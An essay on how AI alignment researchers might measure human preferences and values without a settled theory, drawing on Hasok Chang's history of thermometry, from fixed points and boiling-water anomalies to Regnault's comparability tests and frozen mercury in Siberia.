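# Measuring human values and preferences before there is a theory of them

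## Measuring a quantity before there is a theory of it

Measurement means representing a property of a thing, such as its length or warmth, by a number, a rank or a class. Most instruments in daily use were made by people who already understood the property being measured, but for some quantities the instruments came first. People had usable thermometers long before they had a satisfactory theory of temperature. *Inventing Temperature* (2004), by Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science at Cambridge, describes how they did it.

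AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act according to what people want or value, faces a similar situation. To know whether an attempt has worked, researchers have to find out what people want and value, but there is no agreed theory of either. The question is whether they can measure both without one, by starting with crude procedures and correcting them step by step.

### The coordination problem

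Chang calls the basic difficulty the "problem of nomic measurement" ("nomic" means "concerning laws"). NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture slides on the book, gives it in four steps, which come to this:

1. A scientist wants to measure a quantity X.
2. She cannot observe X directly, so she infers it from something she can observe, Y.
3. The inference needs a law that gives X as a function of Y: X = f(Y).
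4. She cannot discover or test f by experiment, because for that she would need values of X as well as values of Y, and she has no values of X.

With a thermometer, X is the temperature and Y is the height h of the liquid in the tube. The usual f is a straight line. If the liquid stands at h₀ in freezing water and at h₁₀₀ in boiling water, then the temperature is 100 × (h − h₀)/(h₁₀₀ − h₀). This assumes that the liquid expands evenly. When a mercury thermometer reads 50, however, an alcohol one reads 44 and a water one reads 26, although all three agree at 0 and at 100. If temperature is a single quantity, at most one of the three straight lines can be right.

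Trying to escape the circle by using a theory of heat to work out how mercury should expand only adds a second circle, as Chang explains in an interview, The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*, because nobody can establish a trustworthy theory of heat without a thermometer they already trust. Tal (2013), in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, describes the same kind of circle for mass. Physicists test a theory of mass by measuring masses, and they judge whether those measurements are reliable by what they know of how mass relates to force and motion. Philosophers call this circle the coordination problem.

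### Preference and value in the same position

People use the words "preference" and "value" competently and can rank many cases without a theory. Almost anyone would readily say, for example, that a parent values a child's life above a tidy kitchen. But there is no agreed account of what such a ranking measures. It might be the strength of a feeling, a disposition to choose, a judgement the person would stand by on reflection, or something else.

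The four steps apply directly to measuring preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training language models, people compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model (a model that scores answers) to those comparisons. Y is the answer a person picks, X is how much the person prefers it, and f is the developers' assumption about how picks depend on preferences. Collecting more comparisons makes Y more exact but does not test f.

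Measuring values involves a further inference, from what people prefer to what they value, and researchers mostly make it without comment. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart et al., 2026) reviewed 94 papers on value alignment and found that 82% treat preferences as a stand-in for values. About 79% neither define nor describe values, according to *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026), which cites the review and objects that the choices people make in a particular context do not capture everything they value. People can also agree on a word but mean different things by it. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) found conflicting definitions of truthfulness, an apparently uncontroversial value, in people's open-ended answers.

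Researchers can still produce numbers without a theory of what they are measuring. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of work on aligning models with people who disagree, lists four choices that designers of a benchmark for this make, at least implicitly: which construct to measure (preference, value, reasonableness), whose it is, what to observe as evidence of it, and which metric to use to compare models with people. The link between the construct and the observations is again f.

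### Four answers

Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist, reached pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone before him. The existing gauges failed, so he had to devise new ones, with nothing to check them against at the top of the range. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927) he wrote that we mean by a concept "nothing more than a set of operations", a view known as operationalism. On this view, length measured with a ruler and length measured by the travel time of light are, strictly, two concepts. Bridgman allowed them to share a name where both operations work and give the same numbers, but he regarded this as a practical convenience. An operationalist about preference would say that picking between two answers, rating answers from 1 to 7, and talking to an interviewer each define a different concept.

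This removes the circularity, since f needs no test if X simply is the outcome of the procedure. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) explains, it also makes every procedure automatically valid. Nobody can then sensibly ask whether people's choices misrepresent their preferences, which is a question alignment researchers need to ask. The philosopher Carl Hempel added that concepts would multiply without end. Bridgman later conceded that his famous sentence went too far when taken out of context. His theory of meaning has held up less well than his advice that anyone applying a concept to new cases should check that the old and new procedures agree in the range where both work.

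Conventionalists accept that a concept means more than any single procedure for measuring it, but hold that people decide how to link the two. The physicist Ernst Mach argued in 1896 that "equal intervals of temperature" has no definite meaning until people choose a standard liquid, so until then there is no fact about which liquid expands most evenly. Hans Reichenbach argued similarly that no experiment can show that a measuring rod keeps its length when someone moves it, because an undetectable force might be stretching everything in proportion. He therefore took the statement that the rod keeps its length to be a rule for using the word "length". An AI company would be making a similar convention if it declared the majority choice of its paid annotators to be the standard of human preference.

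Tal points out that scientists have had reasons for choosing and changing their standards, so these conventions are less arbitrary than they look. Scientists chose air for the standard thermometer after detailed experiments to find which fluids gave reproducible results. The designers of today's atomic time scale kept it compatible with the older astronomical ones while reducing the uncertainty. A more sophisticated conventionalist would pick whichever standard makes the laws of the subject simplest, but that is of little use for measuring preferences, because the field does not yet have any laws.

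Realists hold that the quantity has a value whether or not anyone measures it, and that measuring is estimating that value. This fits how scientists talk and makes sense of "error". It also explains why quite different instruments often agree, since on this view they respond to the same thing. But it does not solve the problem in step four. The realist believes that only one f is correct and cannot look at X to see which. She can only compare one imperfect measurement with another, and the two may share a bias.

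The realist assumes that a quantity has a value before anyone measures it, which is open to doubt for preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that the responses people give in annotation tasks often express no genuine preference. If someone makes up an answer when asked, there was no prior value for even a better estimator to find. The paper concludes that the question of whether the responses are valid measures of preference comes before the question of how to combine different people's preferences.

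Chang, Bas van Fraassen and Eran Tal have developed the fourth answer, coherentism, since about 2000. They accept that the circle exists but deny that it is vicious. They think the questions "what is X?" and "what counts as measuring X?" cannot be answered separately, but people can improve their answers to both together. On this view, a thermometer is justified by how well its readings fit with other instruments, with theory and with what people already knew about hot and cold.

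### Epistemic iteration

Chang calls the process of improvement epistemic iteration. Chang's 2004 definition, quoted in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism* (Isaac 2019), describes successive stages of knowledge, each building on the one before and created to better serve certain epistemic goals, such as greater precision or consistency. People start with an unproven standard, use it to investigate, and then use the findings to correct it. The first standard of temperature was the feeling of warmth and cold. People trusted the first liquid-filled tubes because the liquid rose when things felt warmer. Later they trusted the tubes over their own skin because the tubes were more consistent.

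Chang's principle of respect for earlier standards is meant to explain why that last step is legitimate. An inquirer has to respect the standard she inherits because she has nowhere else to begin. That standard also ties the new instrument to its subject. If the readings from a tube of liquid had conflicted with what people felt by hand in nearly every case, there would have been no reason to think it measured warmth. Granados Mateo argues in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that scientists use inherited standards without treating them as sacred, and that the justification comes in retrospect, from the corrections those standards made possible. For preferences, the inherited standard would be people's ordinary judgements about what they want. A measure would be redundant if it never overturned any of these judgements, but if it overturned almost all of them, it would be measuring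 something else.

The main problem for coherentists is that a set of beliefs and procedures can be coherent and still be wrong. Chang partly accepts this. He argues that scientific progress cannot mean getting closer to the truth, since nobody can compare a measurement with reality directly. He also allows that an iteration may lead nowhere, as alchemists' attempts to make gold did. Dewulf (2026) objects in *Chang’s Hermeneutic Operational Coherence* that Chang's later work is vague about what constrains a person's judgement that a practice is coherent, which allows a good deal of relativism.

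Isaac thinks the coherentists have conceded too much. In the early twentieth century, Jean Perrin calculated Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a mole of a substance, from the jittering of small grains in a fluid. Robert Millikan's work with charged oil drops relied on different theoretical assumptions but led to nearly the same number. Isaac argues that when such different methods converge on one precise value, they have detected something in the world that does not depend on human interests. This is a good reply for physics but a weaker one for preference, because Isaac counts a procedure as measurement only if distances on its scale carry meaning, and much of the data on preference consists of rankings.

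Tal, who is sympathetic to coherentism, questions whether iteration can work for well-being questionnaires as it did for physical quantities, because the validity of such a questionnaire depends partly on ethical considerations that vary with context. This worry applies at least as strongly to measures of values. Still, coherentism is the only one of the four answers that gives a researcher much to do next, and she can follow it while remaining a cautious realist about what she hopes to find.

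### Readings and results

Tal and others who stress the role of models in measurement distinguish readings from results, which are easy to confuse. A reading (or "indication") is a state of the instrument after use, such as the digits on a display or the marks on a questionnaire. A result (or "outcome") is a claim about the thing measured, usually with an estimate of uncertainty. When a bathroom scale shows 71.3, its owner might conclude that she weighs 70 kilograms, give or take half a kilogram. To get from that reading to that result, she has to assume something about her clothes and about how well the maker calibrated the scale.

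Getting from an instrument's readings to a measurement result always requires a model of the measuring process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* stresses that the same readings can support different results under different models. Even the best instruments need such a model. The official definition of the second refers to a caesium atom at absolute zero, but no clock can reach that temperature, so physicists use a model to calculate the correction.

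When a person picks the left-hand answer on a screen, the pick is a reading, and the claim that she prefers that answer is a result. The result depends on a model of how people respond to the elicitation, which is the whole procedure used to draw out the preference, including the wording, option order, response format and setting. The same distinction applies to research on the preferences of AI systems. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) aims to measure what share of a reported preference belongs to the pairing of an AI model with a particular instrument, rather than to the model alone.

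### What the numbers mean

Even a trustworthy result may contain less information than its digits seem to. In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales into four types, according to which changes one can make to the numbers without losing information about the things measured.

| Scale | Everyday example | What it conveys | Changes that lose nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Blood groups | Same or different | Any one-to-one relabelling |
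| Ordinal | Finishing places in a race | Order | Any change that keeps the order |
| Interval | Temperature in Celsius | Order and the relative size of differences | x → ax + b with a > 0, such as Celsius to Fahrenheit: F = (9/5)C + 32 |
| Ratio | Length in metres | All of that, and ratios | x → ax with a > 0, such as inches to centimetres |

Water at 60°C is not twice as hot as water at 30°C, because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary. Answers on a 1-to-7 scale of agreement usually support even fewer comparisons, because there is no particular reason to think that the step from 5 to 6 is as big as the step from 6 to 7.

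If a rating scale is only ordinal, which answer has the highest average can depend on how the scale is numbered. Suppose two people both give answer A a 3, while answer B gets a 1 from one of them and a 4 from the other. A wins, by an average of 3 to 2.5. But replacing every 4 with a 9 preserves the order of the ratings, and then B wins by 5 to 3, even though neither person has changed their mind. Averaging ratings meaningfully requires at least an interval scale, and anyone who does it has to argue that they have one. Some physicists, including Norman Campbell, denied that ordering alone counted as measurement.

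### How the book reached AI safety

*Inventing Temperature* spread among AI safety researchers largely by recommendation, although it is not about AI. It became popular in the rationality community, an online group interested in reasoning and AI risk, whose members read it as a detailed case of people learning to measure something intangible before their field had settled methods. *on inventing temperature and the realness of properties* describes how its author bought the book in November 2024 but finished it only after joining METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and starting a book club on it there. The post names the "capability" and "alignment" of AI models as properties that still lack good measures, and says there is no straightforward way to validate the measures people propose. Its author expects capability to be harder than temperature to reduce to a single number.

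## The first thermometers, their fixed points and rival fluids

### From touch to thermoscope

People judged heat by touch long before they had thermometers. They could easily tell that a bath was warmer than a snowdrift, but touch is unreliable for smaller differences, and the result depends on what the hand touched a minute earlier. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in lukewarm water, it feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. The 1842 Encyclopaedia Britannica cited this effect as a reason sensation could never provide a tolerable measure of heat.

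The earliest instruments were thermoscopes, which had a bulb and narrow tube holding a fluid that expands as it warms. The level in the tube shows which of two things is hotter but not by how much, so the scale is only ordinal. Even the order depends on the fluid, because water shrinks slightly as it warms from 0°C to 4°C, and a tube of water would show melting ice as hotter than water at 4°C. With a better fluid, a thermoscope settles at the same mark wherever the user puts it in a bowl of lukewarm water.

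People first trusted thermoscopes because the readings mostly matched what they felt, but it can still be reasonable to trust a thermoscope over touch. When one hand has just left warm water and the other cold, the same bowl feels cool to one and warm to the other, and both cannot be right about its temperature. The thermoscope matches what both hands feel in most other situations. Accepting its reading also means rejecting little of what the hands felt, because each is still right that the bowl is cooler or warmer than the water it has just left.

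### The search for fixed points

A maker who wants numbers on the tube needs fixed points, situations that always have the same temperature, so that she can mark them and divide up the space between. She can check whether a situation is fixed with a thermoscope, which has no numbered scale. If the liquid returns to the same scratch on the glass every time the tube goes into melting snow, then melting snow is a good candidate. She does not have to assume that the liquid expands evenly to make this check.

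In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that thermometer makers worked by "Standards kept by each particular Workman", with no agreement between them. NYU's slides reproduce Chang's list of 22 proposals for fixed points, which includes these:

| Proposer | Date | Fixed points |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctorius | c. 1600 | Snow and a candle flame |
| Accademia del Cimento | c. 1640 | The most severe winter cold and the greatest summer heat |
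| Joachim Dalencé | 1688 | The freezing point of water and the melting point of butter; alternatively, ice and a deep cellar |
| Edmond Halley | 1693 | Boiling alcohol and the air of deep caves |
| Isaac Newton | 1701 | Melting snow and blood heat |
| John Fowler | c. 1727 | Freezing water and the hottest water a still hand can bear |
| Anders Celsius | by 1741 | Melting ice and boiling water |

Deep cellars were a sensible choice of fixed point because their temperature hardly changes between summer and winter. But Halley's plan to graduate thermometers in a deep pit was so inconvenient that people soon gave it up, according to the 1797 Encyclopaedia Britannica. Halley also distrusted freezing water because he thought its temperature varied too much. Fowler's upper point relied on the human hand, which the thermometer was supposed to replace as a judge of heat. About 30 scales existed by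 the mid-eighteenth century, and *Anders Celsius and the fixed points of the Celsius scale* notes that only Fahrenheit's, Réaumur's and Celsius's survive today.

### The trouble with boiling water

Boiling water became the usual upper fixed point, but its temperature was not entirely steady. A thermometer made in the 1750s by George Adams, later instrument-maker to King George III, marks two boiling points on its Fahrenheit scale, "begins to boyle" at about 204° and "water boyles vehemently" at 212°. *The Myth of the Boiling Point* (Chang, 2007) traces this distinction to Newton's scale of 1701.

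In 1776 the Royal Society of London appointed a committee of seven to settle how makers should mark the fixed points. Its members included the chemist and physicist Henry Cavendish and the Genevan Jean-André De Luc, one of Europe's leading authorities on thermometers. *The Report of the Committee Appointed by the Royal Society* (Heberden, Planta and colleagues, 1777) found that even the best makers placed the boiling point two or three degrees Fahrenheit apart. When the committee tried several makers' thermometers in steam, the highest and lowest readings differed by 3¼°F.

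The committee traced much of this to two causes. One was air pressure. A rise of one inch on the barometer, from 29½ to 30½, raises the boiling point by 1.59°F, and makers had never agreed on a standard pressure. The other was that many makers heated the bulb but left the mercury in the stem cooler. Mercury expands by about 1/11,500 of its volume for each degree Fahrenheit, so if a stretch of the column 180 degrees long is 100°F too cool, the thermometer reads low by

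180 × 100 / 11,500 ≈ 1.6°F.

The committee told makers to enclose almost the whole thermometer in a covered pot, and to mark the boiling point when the barometer stood at 29.8 inches or apply a correction at other pressures. It chose 29.8 partly for convenience. A pressure of 29.4 inches would have matched the average of the existing thermometers better, but at 29.8 makers would need the correction less often, and the new boiling point would be a simple three-quarters of a degree above De Luc's.

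The committee could not explain other variations. Readings rose by about 0.06°F for each extra inch of water above the bulb, only half the effect the committee expected from the added pressure. Sometimes they also rose when there was more water below the bulb, which Chang calls "even more baffling" in the University of Cambridge page *Royal Society committee on thermometry*. Even after every correction, readings differed from day to day, and the committee admitted, "We do not at all know what this difference could be owing to".

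De Luc had already found a much larger variation. He wanted to know the temperature of "true" boiling, which he took to be the temperature of the thin layer of water touching the hot surface, where bubbles form. No thermometer would fit inside such a thin layer, so he had to approach it indirectly. The University of Cambridge's *De Luc's work on boiling* describes how he went about it:

1. He put small drops of water into hot oil. They exploded into vapour when they reached about 112°C.
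2. He then tried to bring a larger body of water to the same temperature throughout, by heating it slowly in a narrow-necked flask in an oil bath. It boiled in large, occasional bursts, at anything from 100°C to a little over 103°C.
3. He suspected that dissolved air was setting off bubbles too early, so he set out to remove it. He boiled the water, sealed it in a tube while hot and let it cool. The water shrank and left a vacuum, into which more air escaped. This water boiled steadily only when the oil around it reached 140°C, but he did not know how hot the water itself was.
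4. Putting a thermometer into the water let air back in. He therefore sealed one in from the start and shook the flask for four weeks, while he ate, read, took walks and saw his friends. At normal pressure the water reached 112.2°C before it exploded.

By the end De Luc no longer knew what true boiling was, because his water boiled in the ordinary way only when it contained air.

In 1812 the chemist Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac reported that water boiled at 100°C in metal vessels but at 101.2°C in glass ones, and that adding iron filings to the glass vessel removed the difference. In 1842 François Marcet passed 105°C using glass treated with hot sulphuric acid. The University of Cambridge's *The superheating race* reports 137°C for François Donny in 1846, 178°C for Louis Dufour in 1861 (using drops of water suspended in other liquids) and an estimated 200°C for Georg Krebs in 1869. Chang repeated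 some of the simpler experiments in a London laboratory and broadly confirmed the old reports. He found differences of about 3°C between metal, glass and ceramic vessels, and his de-gassed water reached 108–109°C before exploding.

### Why the standard worked anyway

These experimenters took their readings with thermometers whose makers had assumed that water boils at 100°C. This was less self-defeating than it sounds, because water reached the most extreme temperatures only before it boiled, and cooled once bubbles formed. According to the University of Cambridge's *If the boiling point is indefinite, how can thermometers be made?*, De Luc got water to 112°C without boiling, but never recorded more than 103°C in boiling water.

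Most of the remaining variation disappeared when people used natural water and ordinary pots. The air in the water and the slight roughness and dirt of the pots help bubbles to form, so the people who had difficulty getting water to boil at 100°C were mostly those who purified it and cleaned their vessels. If water in a glass vessel still overheated, experimenters used a metal pot or threw in metal chippings, chalk or charcoal.

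The committee's other, more systematic remedy, which Cavendish had proposed, was to hang the thermometer in the steam above the water. In their trials, the reading in steam hardly changed with the depth of the water, the speed of boiling or the position of the bulb. It still varied from day to day, but usually by no more than a quarter of a degree Fahrenheit.

Cavendish had a theory of why the temperature of steam should be steadier than that of the water it came from. When a bubble rises through overheated water, some of the surrounding water evaporates, which absorbs heat and cools the water touching the bubble to the proper boiling point. De Luc objected that steam and water are so thoroughly mixed that each should affect the other's temperature, and he saw nothing to stop steam from cooling further once it had left the water. Cavendish could not calculate whether evaporation would cool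 the water fast enough. The University of Cambridge's *Is the steam point more fixed than the boiling point?* quotes De Luc's proposal to "proceed with immediate tests without dwelling on causes". De Luc accepted the steam procedure because the readings were steadier than he had expected, and the committee recommended it without agreeing on a theory. The committee also approved two methods that used water.

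Marcet gave the procedure better support 65 years later. When he heated water to over 105°C, the steam coming off it was only a few tenths of a degree above 100°C.

De Luc's worry about steam cooling after it leaves the water was justified. Around 1880 the Scottish meteorologist John Aitken let steam into a large glass vessel. In ordinary air the steam condensed into a dense white cloud as it cooled, but when he first filtered the air through cotton wool, no fog formed. Steam needs something to condense on, usually dust, and without it steam can cool well below the temperature at which it normally condenses. Chang concludes that the steam point is no more fixed than the boiling point. Thermometer makers had relied on dusty air without knowing it, although he allows that the water surface inside Cavendish's apparatus may also have helped.

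A fixed point has to be reproducible, but its users do not have to know why it is. While thermometer makers went on using steam, physicists disagreed about what makes water boil. Gay-Lussac emphasised the adhesion of water to the vessel, Désiré Gernez trapped gas, and Charles Tomlinson small solid particles. Their disagreement did not affect the practical instructions. The committee removed the causes of variation it could, such as an unevenly heated stem, corrected for those it could measure, such as air pressure, and tolerated the rest because they were small. For most purposes, even a badly placed boiling point did little harm. An error of 3°F at 212°F shrinks to half a degree at 62°F, so it barely affected weather records.

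This success depended on luck. De Luc had discovered the effect of dissolved air before the committee met. But nobody had yet tried the steam apparatus with filtered air, so the committee could not know that dust mattered too. A fixed point that holds in every trial may still fail when someone improves the apparatus.

### Rival fluids and De Luc's mixtures

Good fixed points settled the two ends of the scale but not the middle, where mercury, alcohol and water thermometers still disagreed. Chang gives their readings in °C, which NYU's slides reproduce:

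| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

De Luc thought he could find out which liquid was right by making samples of water whose temperature he already knew. Equal amounts of water at 0°C and at 100°C, mixed without losing heat, ought to end up at 50°C. More generally, if m₁ grams of water at temperature T₁ are mixed with m₂ grams at T₂, the mixture should have the temperature

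T = (m₁T₁ + m₂T₂) / (m₁ + m₂).

By varying the proportions, De Luc could produce any temperature between freezing and boiling, put a thermometer into the mixture and compare its reading with the calculation. His scale had 80 degrees between the two fixed points. Some of his results for mercury were:

| Calculated temperature | Mercury reading |
|---|---|
| 80 | 80.0 |
| 70 | 69.4 |
| 55 | 53.8 |
| 40 | 38.6 |
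| 20 | 18.9 |
| 5 | 4.6 |
| 0 | 0.0 |

With perfectly even expansion, mercury's level would fall by 5.0 for every 5 degrees of cooling. It fell by 5.3 near the top of the scale and by about 4.6 near the bottom, so mercury read slightly low in the middle. The other liquids were further off. At a calculated 40 degrees, mercury read 38.6, olive oil 37.8, camomile oil 37.2, thyme oil 37.0, saturated salt water 34.9, spirit 33.7 and plain water only 19.2. De Luc wrote of mercury, "Certainly nature gave us this mineral for making thermometers!"

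His formula assumes that water's specific heat is constant, meaning that heating a given amount of water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at every temperature. If the specific heat instead fell steadily by 20% between freezing and boiling, cold water would take more heat to warm by a degree than hot water gives up in cooling by one. Equal parts of freezing and boiling water would then settle at about 47.2°C. That is 37.8 on De Luc's scale, exactly what his olive oil thermometer read, so olive oil would be the best liquid of the group, at least at that point. If the specific heat rose by 20% instead, the mixture would settle at about 52.3°C, and all his thermometers would have larger errors than he thought.

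De Luc could not check whether warming water from 20° to 21° takes as much heat as warming it from 70° to 71°, because he would first have had to know that the two degrees were equal, which is what he was trying to establish. Water's specific heat varies by only about 1% over this range, but nobody could have known that in 1772.

Chemists and physicists had theoretical reasons to doubt the assumption. Many of them thought of heat as a fluid, caloric. In John Dalton's version of the theory, a body's temperature depends on how much caloric it holds relative to its capacity for caloric, much as the water level in a bucket depends on the bucket's width. Mixing hot and cold water slightly reduces their total volume, and Dalton argued in 1808 that this also reduces their capacity, which raises the temperature just as narrowing the bucket would raise the water level. De Luc's mixtures would then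 be hotter than he had calculated. Dalton wrote that until someone settled the question of specific heat, it was "of little use to mix water" to find the true middle temperature.

In 1803, René-Just Haüy had used a rival version of the theory to reach the opposite conclusion. In that version, some caloric combines with matter and does not show up on a thermometer. He thought more of it combines at low temperatures, which would make De Luc's mixtures cooler than calculated. Nobody could observe combined caloric or measure a body's capacity independently, so experimenters had no way to choose between the two corrections.

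Theory seemed more favourable to gases. In 1802 Gay-Lussac and Dalton each found that all gases expand by the same fraction when heated by the same amount, which suggested that the expansion depended only on heat and not on the particular gas. In 1821 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace tried to derive the superiority of the air thermometer from caloric theory. Let ρ be the density of a gas and c the free caloric in each molecule. He argued that the pressure P is proportional to ρ²c² and the temperature T to ρc². It follows that P is proportional to ρT, and since density falls as volume rises, the volume of a gas at constant pressure is proportional to its temperature. The algebra is correct, but nobody could measure c, and the argument depended on assumptions about forces between particles of caloric, a fluid that later physicists decided did not exist. Chang also points out that even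 if temperature alone determines how much a gas expands, as Gay-Lussac and Dalton's result suggests, the expansion need not be linear.

### Regnault's test of comparability

In 1847 Henri Victor Regnault, a French experimental physicist, published a way to avoid these disputes. He asked whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other when he changed details of their construction, rather than trying to show which fluid expands evenly. If two mercury thermometers give different readings in the same bath, at least one of them is wrong, whatever the correct theory of heat. Regnault called this requirement of agreement "comparability".

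For mercury he varied the glass. The table gives the readings of four kinds of mercury thermometer, in °C, when an air thermometer showed the temperature at the head of each column. Chang prints the results, and NYU's slides reproduce them:

| Glass of the mercury thermometer | Air at 150 | Air at 200 | Air at 250 | Air at 300 | Air at 350 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choisy-le-Roi crystal | 150.40 | 201.25 | 253.00 | 305.72 | 360.50 |
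| Ordinary glass | 149.80 | 199.70 | 250.05 | 301.08 | 354.00 |
| Green glass | 150.30 | 200.80 | 251.85 | – | – |
| Swedish glass | 150.15 | 200.50 | 251.44 | – | – |

All four mercury thermometers agreed with the air thermometer at 100°C because Regnault calibrated them there. When the air thermometer read 350°C, the two remaining mercury thermometers read 354.0°C and 360.5°C, a gap of 6.5°C. They disagreed because a mercury thermometer shows the difference between the expansion of the mercury and that of its glass container, and different kinds of glass expand differently. *High Temperatures*, an early twentieth-century handbook, reports from the same experiments that the largest disagreement between 0°C and 100°C was 0.30°C, so the effect had been easy to miss in ordinary use.

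For air he varied the density. His air thermometers kept a quantity of air at constant volume and measured its pressure, which rises with temperature. Leaving small corrections aside, he converted pressure to temperature with the same straight-line formula that makers used for the height of a liquid. One thermometer started at a pressure of 763 millimetres of mercury, the other at 583:

| Denser air (°C) | Thinner air (°C) | Gap |
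|---|---|---|
| 95.57 | 95.57 | 0.00 |
| 155.99 | 155.82 | 0.17 |
| 212.25 | 212.27 | 0.02 |
| 239.17 | 239.21 | 0.04 |
| 281.07 | 280.85 | 0.22 |
| 339.68 | 339.39 | 0.29 |

The two thermometers never differed by more than about 0.3°C. In another series, printed in *High Temperatures*, one thermometer started at nearly twice the pressure of the other, and the largest difference was 0.13°C. This is partly because a gas expands about twenty times as much as mercury, so the expansion of the glass affects the readings far less.

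Hydrogen and carbon dioxide thermometers agreed with air thermometers to within about 0.2°C, which Regnault considered no larger than his experimental error. But a sulphur dioxide thermometer read 317.73°C where air read 320.68°C, so using a gas did not guarantee agreement. Regnault settled on air and announced that he would use nothing else above 100°C.

Regnault's air thermometer still relied on mercury thermometers, the type he had just discredited, to measure the temperature of the air in the thin connecting tubes outside the heated bulb. Chang defends this because the tubes held little air and were at moderate temperatures, where mercury thermometers agree well with each other and with air thermometers. Regnault was also testing whether the final readings agreed, and a serious error from the tubes could have shown up as a disagreement. His use of the old standard to build a better one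 is a small example of epistemic iteration.

Regnault needed much less theory than De Luc. When a mercury thermometer disagreed with De Luc's calculation, a defender of mercury could blame the calculation by saying that heat had escaped or that water's specific heat varied. The physicist Pierre Duhem later argued more generally that an experiment tests a group of assumptions together and cannot by itself show which of them is false. Regnault needed almost none of these assumptions, because when two mercury thermometers in the same bath disagree, there is no calculation to blame. Chang calls this strategy "minimalist overdetermination", which means determining the same quantity more than once and removing as many assumptions as possible from the comparison. A researcher could apply the same strategy to a measure of preference before anyone had a theory of preference.

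Regnault assumed that the bath had a single temperature, so the readings of 354.0 and 360.5 could not both be right. Chang calls this assumption the principle of single value, the principle that a real physical property has at most one definite value in a given situation. The argument about the lukewarm bowl relied on it too. Chang thinks that neither logic nor experience can prove the principle. In practice, no experiment could refute it either, because anyone who accepts it will blame conflicting readings on the instruments. Chang regards it as part of what people mean by calling a property real, and he accepts that such principles might be false. The principle is easy to accept for the temperature of a well-stirred bath but harder to accept for preferences, because someone might sincerely give different answers to two wordings of the same question without either answer being a mistake.

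Regnault's test could rule out a type of thermometer but could not prove one correct. If air expands unevenly, all air thermometers will be wrong in the same way and will still agree. The test also might not have singled out one type, because every type could have failed it, or several could have passed while disagreeing with one another.

Later in the century Pierre Chappuis, working much more precisely at the International Bureau of Weights and Measures near Paris, found small but systematic differences between hydrogen, nitrogen and carbon dioxide thermometers. The nitrogen and carbon dioxide thermometers differed by up to about 0.06°C between 0°C and 100°C, too little for Regnault to have noticed. The Bureau therefore had to pick one gas, and chose hydrogen at a specified starting pressure.

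Regnault's preference for air held up well. James Joule and William Thomson later showed that his air thermometers agreed closely with a scale derived from the theory of heat, as *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer* notes. But Regnault had no such theory in 1847. His comparisons also stopped at about 340°C, far below the temperature of a potter's kiln.

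## Measuring heat and cold beyond the range of the thermometer

A mercury thermometer works only while its mercury is liquid, between about −38°F and 675°F. Siberian winters can be colder than that, and a potter's kiln is much hotter. People agreed that one kiln could be hotter than another, but to measure the difference they needed a new instrument, and they had no trusted thermometer to check it against.

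### Frozen mercury in Siberia

Johann Gmelin, a professor at the Imperial Academy in St Petersburg, explored Siberia from 1733 to 1743. In January 1735 his mercury thermometer fell to −120°F. He wrote that the thermometer left no doubt about the cold because, unlike the senses, it could not be deceived. In *A Comparison of Different Thermometrical Observations in Sibiria* (1753), William Watson accepted Gmelin's readings as proof that such cold existed and noted that they agreed with many others taken elsewhere in Siberia on Gmelin's instructions.

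In fact the mercury had frozen. Mercury shrinks a great deal as it freezes, so the reading can drop by hundreds of degrees while the air gets hardly any colder. Charles Blagden's *History of the Congelation of Quicksilver* (1783) identifies several signs of this in Gmelin's journal. In one case, in the winter of 1737–38, the thermometer stood at −46°F for two days, dropped to −108°F, and then rose to −19°F within half an hour. Blagden thought this happened because the weather was getting milder. On his account, the thread of mercury in the tube had frozen and stuck, and it sank towards the bulb when it melted. Then the mercury in the bulb melted too, expanded and pushed the thread back up.

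Gmelin had an earlier chance to discover this. A colleague, probably the astronomer Louis de l'Isle de la Croyère, told him that the mercury in his barometer had frozen. Gmelin blamed moisture left over from cleaning the mercury. He argued that the same mercury, once dried, stayed liquid in even greater cold, but he measured that cold with a mercury thermometer.

Joseph Adam Braun, a professor at the same academy, proved in December 1759 that mercury freezes. He cooled thermometers in a mixture of nitric acid and snow, broke one open and found solid metal that flattened under a pestle. But he trusted the readings he had taken as the mercury cooled, and people at first put its freezing point at five or six hundred degrees below zero.

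### Hutchins's experiment and Pouillet's check

Thomas Hutchins, governor of a trading post on Hudson Bay, measured the freezing point properly in the winter of 1781–82. Henry Cavendish designed the apparatus, and the chemist Joseph Black independently proposed nearly the same method. Cavendish, in *Observations on Mr. Hutchins's Experiments for Determining the Degree of Cold* (1783), explains how it worked:

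1. A small mercury thermometer sits inside a glass cylinder filled with more mercury, and the cylinder goes into a freezing mixture.
2. While the mercury in the cylinder is part solid and part liquid, it stays at its freezing point, just as a mixture of ice and water does.
3. The thermometer inside stops at that temperature. Because it gets no colder, its own mercury should stay liquid.
4. A second mercury thermometer goes directly into the freezing mixture. As long as it keeps falling, its mercury is still freezing, so the mixture must be cold enough.

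Hutchins's *Experiments for Ascertaining the Point of Mercurial Congelation* (1783) gives the readings almost minute by minute. In the first experiment the unprotected thermometer fell from −60°F to −448°F in fourteen minutes, while the enclosed one stayed at −40°F.

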